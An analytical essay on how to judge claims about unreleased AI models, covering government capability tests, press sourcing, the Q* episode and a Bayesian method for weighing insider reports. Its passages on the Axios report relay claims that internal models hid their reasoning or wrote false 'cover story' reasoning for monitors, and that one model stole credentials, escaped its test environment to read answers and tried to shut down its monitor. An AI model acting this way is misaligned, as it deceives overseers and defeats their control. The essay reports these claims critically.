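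Anthropic quickly cited the second round of tests. The blogger Zvi, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, quotes Logan Graham, who heads Glasswing at Anthropic, as writing that AISI and the security company XBOW had confirmed "a step change in autonomous cybersecurity capabilities". AISI agreed that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both substantially exceeded the previous trend, in which the length of hacking tasks that models could complete doubled every 4.7 months. But it could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Its time-limit series did not help answer this, because Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time.

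AISI's work supports the half of Anthropic's claim about carrying out attacks, but it provides much less evidence on the other half, about finding unknown flaws in real software. Epoch AI tried to judge both. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, on an index that mostly measures the ability to write exploits. The index includes AISI's results, so it is only partly an independent check.

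Epoch AI found that 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked networking software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Anthropic's claim about finding flaws may be right, but nobody had shown how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from a bigger search.

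### CAISI's test of GLM-5.2

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it claimed that the model was the strongest open model at coding and that it ranked between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when all three used similar numbers of tokens. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
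|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions, public) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software, public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench (writing exploits, public) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at coding when it came out. It rejected the comparison with Opus because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on PortBench than even the older Opus 4.6. Overall, CAISI judged the model similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The model was closer to the frontier at hacking, where it was about level with Opus 4.6 from February.

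The margins of error on these scores mostly cover random variation between runs and tasks, and a different set-up can change a score by more than the margin. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, plus or minus 0.9 points, while the joint assessment of Kimi K3 scored GLM-5.2 at 24%. CAISI also warned that GLM-5.2 might behave differently through Z.ai's own service, especially in tests of its safeguards.

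UK AISI also tested GLM-5.2 and reached a similar conclusion. It found that the model matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. This is good support for CAISI's finding on hacking, because the two bodies used different tasks.

Officials could check Z.ai's claim so thoroughly partly because anyone can download the model. The results for Mythos Preview in the same table are more unusual because most people could not use that model. CAISI included them only for comparison.

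### One agency as standard-setter and judge

Classified tests can go wrong in all these ways, and fewer people can notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 on these grounds. Like Nolan, the federation reads the order as letting the NSA's director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it. It argues that this makes the process less credible, because no outside party with the right expertise can catch a mistake.

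It proposes to solve this by bringing in assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profits that work for a government sponsor. It suggests four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

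The federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time and resources. It considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff. But the review can last at most 30 days, which leaves little time for another assessor.

The proposal would also make the assessors more independent of the companies than of the NSA. The centres it names work for the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, and the NSA sponsors one of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. They could still catch technical errors, which is the federation's main concern, but they might hesitate to contradict their sponsor in public.

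### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI's independence was in question well before officials renamed it. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily.

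In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that its findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

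The pause was not complete, because the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments are both dated July. Both found that a Chinese model was behind American ones. AISI's separate results suggest that the GLM-5.2 findings are sound. But if officials publish mainly the results that suit them, readers will get a misleading picture even when every result is correct.

In October Reuters relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. An unnamed White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said the commerce secretary had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the centre.

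On 8 November the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. Critics, including Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, feared that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

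The White House did not answer the agency's questions about CAISSI. It replied with a general statement that Trump had set up the Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership. Administration officials have separately told CNN, in a story carried by KEYT, that sharing AI oversight among several departments suits a technology that affects so many industries.

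No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a CAISI test result. The centre answers to the commerce secretary, who serves the president, so it was never strictly independent of the administration. But the White House negotiates with the companies over releases, and an office that wants a particular outcome can influence testing without changing a score, by choosing which models to test, how long to spend on them and what to publish. If CAISI disclosed which version of a model it tested, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place, as AISI did for much of its work on Mythos, outsiders could at least look for signs of such influence.

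## How inside information reaches the press and what is lost on the way

Government testers with access to an unreleased model can run it and count its successes. Reporters almost never can, so they rely on what people tell them or on documents they are given. The claim can change unintentionally when a colleague retells what the insider saw, a reporter summarises it, an editor cuts it to a headline or other outlets rewrite the story.

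### Routes to a reporter

Companies give reporters much of this information themselves. OpenAI "shared first with Axios" that it was slowing the release of Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company that gives one outlet a story early can expect prominent coverage, and the outlet gets a story its rivals don't have. The information may well be accurate, but the company has chosen which facts to release and when. In April 2026 Logan Graham of Anthropic spoke by name about Mythos Preview in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), predicting that other companies would release models with similar powers in six to 18 months. Graham's stated reason for speaking, that the security industry needed to prepare, is plausible, but customers could also learn from the interview that Anthropic was ahead.

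In an authorised background briefing, an executive, official or press officer speaks with their employer's approval but without being named, so an unnamed source is not always a dissenter. The White House official who confirmed in August that the testing framework was final may have spoken this way. Organisations use these briefings to explain details they don't want to defend in public, to see how people react to a plan, or to criticise a rival without starting an open quarrel.

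Employees, former employees, contractors and investors also talk without permission. Some are alarmed and hope publicity will change a decision. Others have a grievance, are losing an internal argument, stand to gain financially, or enjoy having inside knowledge. One person can have several of these motives, and a bad motive does not make a claim false. Current staff take a real risk, because the laws that protect them when they warn officials mostly do not cover talking to reporters.

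A leaked document preserves the exact wording, so the reporter doesn't have to rely on anyone's memory. But somebody chose which document to leak, and it may be an old draft or present only one side of an argument. Documents also come out through lawsuits, one of which produced a several-year-old Anthropic slide that summed up the future the company wanted as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Although someone at Anthropic did write those words, the slide is weak evidence of what the company thinks now.

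When information gets out by accident, as it did with Mythos in March 2026, there is no leaker's motive to weigh. But the leaked document was a draft announcement that Anthropic had written for the public, so the description of the model was the company's own. The system card of 7 April gave outsiders test results to compare with that description.

### The terms of a conversation

A reporter and a source should agree on how the reporter may use information before the source shares it. The Associated Press publishes definitions of the usual terms. "On the record" means the reporter may publish the information and name the source. "On background" means the reporter may publish it under conditions negotiated with the source, usually that the source is described by position instead of named. "Off the record" means the reporter may not publish it, but can try to get the same information from someone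 else. Not everyone uses the terms the same way, and a source who says "this is on background" may mean something closer to off the record.

The AP allows anonymity only for information, not opinion or speculation, and only if the information is vital to the story and unavailable on other terms. The source must be reliable and in a position to know directly. A manager has to approve, and the AP normally wants more than one source. It makes a rare exception for an authoritative person whose account is so detailed that its accuracy is not in question. Its reporters may not attribute a claim only to "a source". They must describe the person as fully as they can and explain why he or she wants anonymity, as the agency did in November when it wrote that two former officials were trying to protect CAISI's current staff from repercussions.

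Reuters similarly requires its unnamed sources to have direct knowledge of the matter or to represent an authority that has it. Its handbook treats a story with a single unnamed source as an exception that needs a supervisor's approval. That source must be a policymaker or participant with first-hand knowledge, or an official representative speaking on background.

Neither agency claims that a particular number of sources makes a story true, and readers can seldom tell how well a newsroom followed its own rules. "A person familiar with the matter" could be the engineer who trained the model or someone who heard about it secondhand. Named sources can be just as far from the events. In August, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) quoted Dan Shipper, chief executive of the company Every, on the "real concern" among researchers after the attack on Hugging Face.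 Shipper ran a different company, and said the problem was "apparently" more widespread than the researchers had first thought.

A second source may also add less than it seems to when both sources rely on the same person. The Information's two sources on the staged release of GPT-5.6, for example, were both describing Altman's remarks at the same staff session. They are good evidence of what he said, but if he had misdescribed what the government wanted, both would have passed on the same mistake.

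### OpenAI's Q*

The famous reports about Q* (pronounced "Q-star") in November 2023 rested on little evidence. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November and reinstated him within days. On 22 November Reuters reported that, before the dismissal, several staff researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Its sources, two people "familiar with the matter", named the letter as one factor in a longer list of the board's grievances. Reuters had not seen the letter, the researchers who wrote it had not replied to requests for comment, and the sources did not specify which dangers it described.

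Reuters had two sources for the letter but only one for most of what it reported about the model. That person said some people at OpenAI thought Q* could be a breakthrough in the search for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. The source also said that Q*, given vast computing resources, could solve certain math problems at the level of grade-school students, and that this had made researchers very optimistic. Reuters said it could not verify the model's abilities.

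Public models could already do arithmetic of this kind. OpenAI had reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 correctly answered 92% of the questions in a standard set of grade-school word problems. If Q* was a breakthrough, it was because of how it reached its answers or how quickly its scores were rising with more computing. Someone inside the company would have known this, but a reader who was told only the level of the problems and that the model might threaten humanity could not see why a model that solved such problems might be dangerous.

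The same day, The Information reported that OpenAI had made a technical advance and that Q* could solve mathematical problems it had not seen before. This was evidence that the project existed, but it did not settle whether there had been a letter. The Verge, a technology news site, then cited a person familiar with the matter who said that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal.

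An internal message might have resolved the dispute, but the two sides described it differently. One of Reuters' sources said OpenAI had acknowledged both the project and the letter in a message to staff. A company spokesperson said the message, from the executive Mira Murati, had only alerted staff to certain media stories without commenting on their accuracy. Both descriptions could be honest if Murati wrote something like "there are reports about Q* and a letter to the board", because an employee could have read that as confirmation and the spokesperson could have denied that it was.

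The two accounts of the letter can be reconciled in a similar way. Researchers may have written a letter that never reached the board, or that reached only one director, or they may have raised concerns in a form that one source would call a letter and another would not. Somebody may also have been wrong. A week later Altman told The Verge that he had no particular comment on "that unfortunate leak". It is hard to see why he would call it that unless some of the information was real, but he did not say which part.

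There is better evidence on whether Q* led to Altman's dismissal, and it suggests that Q* did not. Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days, wrote before the Reuters story appeared that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that an outside law firm's review had attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI commissioned that review and had an interest in the result, but Shear had taken the job only after asking for the board's reasons.

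### The Axios report of 24 November 2026

The Axios report on unreleased models draws on a much larger group of sources. Mills cites "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates" at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to them, many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be safely released, and the models had become difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Several employees of leading AI companies also felt that their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

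Two dozen sources is a large number for one story, and makes it very unlikely that the debates were invented. But it doesn't show how many employees hold the view. The description "familiar with the internal debates" doesn't specify how many of the sources worked at either company, how many had used the models, or how many other people Mills had approached. A source can know a lot about an argument among colleagues without having seen the test results that started it.

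Worried employees also have more reason to call a reporter than their colleagues do. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and 5% of them, or 250, think its best model can never be released safely. If one in ten of those 250 talks to a reporter and only one in a thousand of the others does, the reporter will hear from 25 people who hold the view and about five who don't. More than four-fifths of the sources would then hold a view shared by only 5% of the staff. The true share at Anthropic or OpenAI could be far higher, but a count of sources can't establish it, and "many employees" could describe either a small share or a large one.

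The sources also said that both companies had models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Mills gives no model name, test or score for this claim. The phrase covers every field at once, although Astra's lead over Sol had varied widely between fields. In August Anthropic had been much more restrained, calling Model 2 a "noticeable improvement", though that model may have had stronger successors by November.

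Mills cites public evidence that unreleased models are powerful. A mathematician at Anthropic had used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems, and unreleased models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Readers can check these examples without trusting anonymous sources, and the proof is stronger evidence than the impressions of two dozen people. But the proof is evidence only about mathematics, so it doesn't support the sources' broader comparison.

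Some statements in the article may have passed through more than one person. One sentence uses "researchers say" for the claim that the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or written false "cover story" reasoning for human monitors, but ends with "sources say". If the sources were not those researchers, the claim is at least second-hand. Mills also gives no source for the judgement that researchers "haven't found technical solutions for controlling the most advanced models". Many experts would agree, but whether existing methods count as solutions is part of the debate that the article describes.

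The AP's rule against anonymous opinion would have excluded some of this material. An unnamed researcher told Mills that if models become smarter than people, they "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". This is a forecast, and the AP has its rule because readers cannot judge how much weight to give such a claim without knowing what the researcher works on. Axios does not have to follow the AP's rules, and here the staff's opinions were themselves the news. In such a story, it matters even more how many people hold the opinion and what their jobs are.

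The companies' replies, as Axios printed them, neither confirmed nor disputed that employees were worried or that the internal models were much stronger. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

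Part of the account already had support on the record. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had chosen not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. So at least one company had finished a model and held it back. But a company can hold back one version until a better one is ready without concluding that such models can never be released.

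A commenter on Slashdot dismissed the whole story as a familiar sales pitch, in which the next model is always too amazing to release. Companies do benefit when people think their secret models are extraordinary, and Anthropic had listed its shares only five days earlier. But accusing executives of ignoring danger and wanting training to stop, as the sources did, is a poor way to promote a company. A sales motive therefore explains the phrase "far more powerful" better than it explains the rest of the story.

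### How other outlets rewrote it

Axios made the first change. In its article, "sources" describe what "many employees" believe. The headline, "AI employees sound alarm: models too powerful to ever release", presents the employees as the speakers and adds "ever", which makes the claim stronger than saying the models cannot be safely released now. Axios used a second title for search engines and social media, in which employees feared that the models were "too unsafe to release". Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) combined the two titles.

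Slashdot otherwise copied the article's own words, but its extract left out the sentence in which Mills says that internal models have not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. It also stopped before the companies' replies. These omissions made the story more alarming than the original, although every sentence that remained was accurate.

Other outlets wrote their own versions. 凤凰网's *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告* (2026), a long Chinese account on a news portal, is timestamped 44 minutes after Axios published, which would have been enough time for a translation but hardly for new interviews. Its headline attributes the warning to employees, while its text attributes it to "sources", which is more accurate. The same day, Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026) and TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful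 to Ever Release* (2026) covered the story for readers of political and celebrity news, and Faisal's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (2026) covered it for a Pakistani technology site. Two days later, the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 republished a social media account's article, *AI“奥本海默”时刻* (2026), whose title compares the situation to Oppenheimer's.

| Mills | Rewrite | Change in meaning |
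|---|---|---|
| Sources "inside and outside those companies" | 虎嗅网: interviews with more than 20 insiders at the two companies | Outsiders become insiders |
| "Many employees" no longer believe in safe release | Faisal: "Employees" no longer believe in it | The view seems to belong to staff in general |
| Employees doubt that the models "can be safely released" | TMZ: some believe they "should never be released" | A doubt about safety becomes a permanent ban |
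| "Difficult, if not impossible" to contain or control | Faisal: in some cases impossible | A possibility becomes something that has happened |
| Headline: "too powerful to ever release" | Raw Story: 'too dangerous to release', in quotation marks | Power becomes danger, apparently in the staff's own words |
| A mathematician used Claude to "present a proof" | 凤凰网: Claude helped to give an approach to a proof | A finished proof becomes an idea for one |
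| Both companies say they may slow down | 虎嗅网: Anthropic's view was the opposite of OpenAI's | Compatible replies become a disagreement |

Most of these changes make the story more dramatic, but the one about the Riemann hypothesis makes it less dramatic, probably because a translator was hurried or cautious. Several rewrites are more careful in the body than in the headline and summary, so someone who reads only the headline and summary gets the less accurate version. Faisal credits Axios and its "more than two dozen sources" in the opening paragraph, and 虎嗅网 mentions, some way into the article, that outside researchers were among those interviewed.

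Attribution suffered most in the 虎嗅网 article. It never names Axios, referring only to interviews by "media". It attributes to insiders the explanation that reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to train a model, which Mills gives as background in her own words. It also attributes to Anthropic insiders, without citing an outlet or document, a detailed story about an unreleased model that stole credentials, broke out of its test environment to read the answers, and tried to shut down the program monitoring it. The incident may be real, but a reader cannot tell whether someone confided it to a reporter or the writer found it in a public document, such as one of the safety reports in which companies describe such behaviour. Those two sources would need checking in different ways.

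The same article cites the system card for Astra, which is more useful than any anonymous remark about models hiding their reasoning. According to the card, Astra could control its written reasoning on instruction in 60.9% of tests, compared with 16.1% for Sol. These figures measure an ability and show how fast it grew between the two models, but they do not show that Astra deceives anyone.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

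Axios published a second report the next morning, and this time the chief executive it described objected. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) opens by describing "a common view inside Anthropic" that humanity should give up "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. Critics told Mills that this was a slippery slope towards losing free will. The headline, "AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will", presented the critics' prediction of where the view might lead as the view itself.

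Further down, the common view becomes "a consensus" that "has developed among some employees", according to people familiar with internal discussions. A consensus among some employees is just a group who agree, and the group could be small. These employees reportedly think that humanity "will — and in many cases should —" hand over authority. The difference between "will" and "should" matters, because a person who expects a handover may dread it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, drew this distinction when he told Mills that the view was extraordinarily common in AI safety circles: "People don't always think it's good. Some people do."

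The claims about Amodei rest mostly on his public statements, so anyone can check them. In February he told the New York Times that people would really want AI to take over "life-critical" decisions. His essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people. Mills also reports Amodei's view that people will often want to "stay in charge", even when AI would make better decisions.

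Amodei replied on X that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He had a "mixed" view of letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and thought limits might be necessary on AI that builds its successors. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, explains that Amodei complained the report had blurred the difference between handing governance to AI and letting it complete particular tasks.

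That complaint is a fair criticism of the headline. Turning over a "life-critical" decision may only mean trusting a machine to drive or to read a scan, and people can do that while still electing their government. The complaint is less convincing about the essay, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, though Amodei had offered the idea only as a possibility. Castro notes that Amodei pointed to earlier essays and interviews in favour of democratic oversight. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic. He argued instead, in a passage carried by Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), that no careful reader of his work could reasonably have drawn the conclusion he was rejecting.

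His denial was also compatible with one of the report's main claims, that some employees favour handing over some decisions. Amodei said that he himself does not favour giving up free will, but a chief executive can sincerely reject a view that some of his staff hold. Anthropic's spokesperson likewise told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Neither statement is about what employees think. Axios told Castro that it stood by the report, which "speaks for itself".

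The claim that the companies clashed is weaker still. Castro points out that Altman had that same month rejected a gradual handover of society's future to AI as a "terrible idea", the phrase Amodei then used. According to Constantin, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed with Amodei's criticism of slogans about human control. Executives at rival companies had an obvious interest in presenting Anthropic as the company that wants machines in charge. Anthropic had its own reasons to deny this quickly. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, notes that Anthropic's newly listed shares had dipped below their first-day price that Wednesday.

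The claim lost detail as it spread. "Some decision-making power" in the first paragraph became "free will" in the headline. By the next day, BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) reported Amodei's denial that he wanted humans simply to "surrender", which nobody in the original report had said he wanted. Someone who read only the denial would learn that Amodei had rejected an extreme position, but might never learn what he had said about life-critical decisions.

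### What anonymity made public

Without anonymous sources, the public would have known much less about the events of 2026. These sources described the government's request to release GPT-5.6 in stages, its control over the lists of partners with early access, and the NSA's request for a pause in cryptography research. Most of what outsiders know about the contents of the withheld testing framework also comes from anonymous sources.

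Such reports can also force a reply. After newspapers reported the cryptographic discoveries, Anthropic, OpenAI and the NSA all responded on the record. The replies to the Axios report of 24 November were less informative, but Anthropic did say on the record that an internal model is not safe merely because it stays inside the company. Officials or shareholders can quote that statement to Anthropic later, which they could not do with a remark from an unnamed researcher.

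Named statements have drawbacks too. On 28 July 2026, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Notebookcheck counted 1,293 names two days later, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Readers could see who had signed and how many. But Fortune (2026) found the wording "notably careful and slightly vague", and a text that more than a thousand people and several executives can sign is unlikely to describe an alarming test result or accuse management of ignoring one. Reporters usually have to get that kind of information from someone who can speak without losing their job.

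Outlets could protect anonymous sources and still pass on more of what they know. Reporters can withhold every name while stating how many sources are current employees, how many have used the model, how many people they asked, and whether anyone disagreed. They can also ask what "far more powerful" refers to and print the answer. Sometimes even these details would give too much away. If only five people had access to a model in the week it did something alarming, describing a source as "an employee who used it" would nearly identify them.

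## How to weigh an insider's claim

Readers of a report about an unreleased model seldom learn how many people the reporter asked and almost never see the evidence, but they can still work out how much the report should change their minds. The method below draws on probability theory, economists' work on what people with private information choose to reveal, and a rating system that intelligence services use for informants. It is most useful for breakthrough claims, meaning claims that a large advance in AI capability has happened in private or is about to happen.

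### Make the claim checkable

The phrase "far more powerful" in the Axios report of 24 November is too vague to turn out false. To judge such a claim, a reader has to rewrite it so that it could turn out false, stating what the model can do, by when outsiders will know, and how someone will measure it. One such version would be "By 30 June 2027, OpenAI or Anthropic will release a model that scores at least 80% on Terminal-Bench when an outside tester runs it." Astra scored 57.9% on that test at its launch, so 80% would be a large improvement in one field.

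If an insider's claim doesn't name a field, any success anywhere will look like confirmation, and if it doesn't give a date, a supporter can always reply that the advance is still coming. The measure needs the most care. Astra did far better on one version of ExploitBench than on the other, so two people who had agreed to use ExploitBench without specifying the version could both claim to have been right.

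Rewriting also separates claims that sound alike. A leading company nearly always has some unreleased model better than its public ones, so a source who confirms this adds almost nothing. The model is much less likely to be far ahead in every field, so a reader needs stronger evidence to believe that claim.

The rewritten claim may differ slightly from what the source meant. A true claim can also fail the test if the company keeps its model for internal use or switches it off, as OpenAI reportedly did with the unit distance model. It helps to write down a second way to confirm the claim, such as a published proof.

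### Update the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, writes the rule in this form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader gives a breakthrough claim a 5% chance before hearing from any source. The odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 1 to 19. Suppose a source would say "yes" with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so one "yes" raises the odds to 4 to 19. This is a probability of 4 ÷ (4 + 19), or about 17%.

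| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One source says yes | 4 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Three independent sources say yes | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 64 to 19 | 77% |
| Three sources say yes, with an even chance that all repeat one person | about 6.3 | 6.3 to 19 | 25% |

Only the ratio of the two probabilities affects the result. A cautious source who would say yes with probability 0.4 if the claim were true and 0.1 if it were false has a ratio of 4, so that source is as informative as the one in the example. A promoter who would say yes with probability 0.9 whether or not the claim were true has a ratio of 1, so the promoter's answer is not evidence either way.

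### Common origin

The last row of the table describes a possible common origin, the case in which several apparent sources are repeating one person, document or demonstration. If three sources share an origin, they are in effect one source, and all say yes with probability 0.8 when the claim is true and 0.2 when it is false. If they are independent, the chance that all three say yes is 0.8³ = 0.512 when the claim is true and 0.2³ = 0.008 when it is false. With an even chance of each case, the reader takes the averages:

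- if the claim is true, (0.8 + 0.512) ÷ 2 = 0.656;
- if the claim is false, (0.2 + 0.008) ÷ 2 = 0.104.

The likelihood ratio is 0.656 ÷ 0.104, or about 6.3, which gives the 25% in the table.

The answer is much lower than the midpoint between 17% and 77% because agreement is evidence of a common origin. Three independent people would all back a false claim less than 1% of the time, while three people repeating the same mistaken colleague would always agree. After three yeses, the chance of a common origin therefore rises from 50% to about 87%. Even if the chance of a common origin had started at one in ten, the claim's probability would be 51% instead of 77%.

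More sources do not solve the problem. If there is an even chance that the sources all got the claim from one person, then ten unanimous sources leave it with about a 19% chance of being true, which is lower than the figure for three. Even if the claim were true, at least one of ten independent people would probably have said no, so their agreement suggests that they all heard it from the same person.

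The number of sources also means little unless we know how many people were asked. In this example, each "no" divides the odds by 4. If a reporter asks six people and three say yes, the answers cancel out and the claim stays at 5%. But the reporter might ask 20 people and mention only those who said yes. If the claim is false and the 20 answer independently, four will still say yes on average, and at least three will say yes 79% of the time. If the claim is true, at least three will almost certainly say yes. A report that "at least three sources" support the claim then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.26, which raises the probability only from 5% to 6%.

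### What the speaker gains

The 0.2 in the example is the chance that a source will back a false claim, and it depends partly on what the source stands to gain. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a listener can learn from a speaker who has a stake in the listener's decision. The model covers cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker gives up nothing to make and that the listener cannot check.

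In the simplest version of the model, a speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here the speaker is a company, and the number is the size of an advance in its unreleased AI system. An official who does not know the number chooses how strongly to respond, on the same scale, and wants the response to match the advance. The company wants a response that is higher than the advance by a fixed amount *b*, its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wanted, and both sides know *b*.

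Suppose a company wants the official to overestimate its advance by 0.1 (*b* = 0.1), and the official takes exact figures at face value. A company with an advance of 0.5 will then report 0.6. If the official starts subtracting 0.1, the company will report 0.7, and so on, until the official can no longer learn anything from exact figures. A speaker who calculates this way can convey only broad categories.

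With two categories, "small" and "large", the dividing line *t* must satisfy one condition: a company exactly on the line must not care which word it uses. Otherwise companies near the line would switch words. The official responds to "small" with the midpoint of that category, *t*/2, and to "large" with (1 + *t*)/2. A company on the line wants a response of *t* + *b*, so it is indifferent only if *t* + *b* lies halfway between those two responses:

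*t* + *b* = (1 + 2*t*)/4, which gives *t* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With *b* = 0.1, the line falls at 0.3. The official responds with 0.15 to "small" and 0.65 to "large". A company at 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two.

The model can have more categories when the bias is smaller. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same indifference condition makes each category longer than the one below it by 4*b*. The *N* lengths must add up to 1, so the shortest is (1 − 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*)/*N*, which is positive only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1. With *b* = 0.1, that expression is 0.4 for two categories and 1.2 for three, so at most two distinct messages are possible. A bias of 0.01 allows seven, and at 0.25 or more the official learns nothing.

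Of the two surviving messages, the official learns more from "small", which covers only 30% of the scale, than from "large", which covers 70%. Anthropic's modest description of Model 2 as a "noticeable improvement" therefore deserves some extra weight if the company gains from seeming far ahead. But a company that wants quick approval may prefer officials to think its model is less dangerous than it is. The bias would then be reversed, and "small" would be the less informative message.

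A larger audience can make a speaker less informative. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) extends the model to conversations with witnesses. In one example, a private bias of δ becomes δ + δ² when others are listening. With δ = 0.08, the speaker could convey three distinct messages in private but only two in front of witnesses. This is one reason an official may learn more from a closed meeting than from a press conference, although outsiders cannot check what the company said in the meeting.

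Cheap talk conveys no information if the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives the example of a job applicant who wants the highest possible wage regardless of ability and will make whatever claim brings it. A start-up describing its secret model to investors is in much the same position if it wants the highest possible valuation.

An insider's comparison can sometimes be credible when a boast would not be. Sobel describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a speaker can credibly rank several quantities even if listeners would not believe claims about the level of any one of them. An insider who says that a model has improved much more at mathematics than at programming concedes smaller gains in programming, which makes the claim about mathematics more believable. The result depends on conditions that real conversations may not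 meet, such as the two fields being similar in how they matter to the insider and to the listener.

In the laboratory studies that Hasani Balyani and colleagues review, people often reveal more than the theory predicts. The researchers also put eight language models in the speaker's role. The models mostly reported the true number plus their bias rather than a broad category, so a listener who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the truth. A real employee may be similarly candid. A source who always exaggerates by about the same amount is still useful to a reporter who has known them for years, but a reader with one anonymous quotation cannot estimate the exaggeration.

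### Acts that cost something

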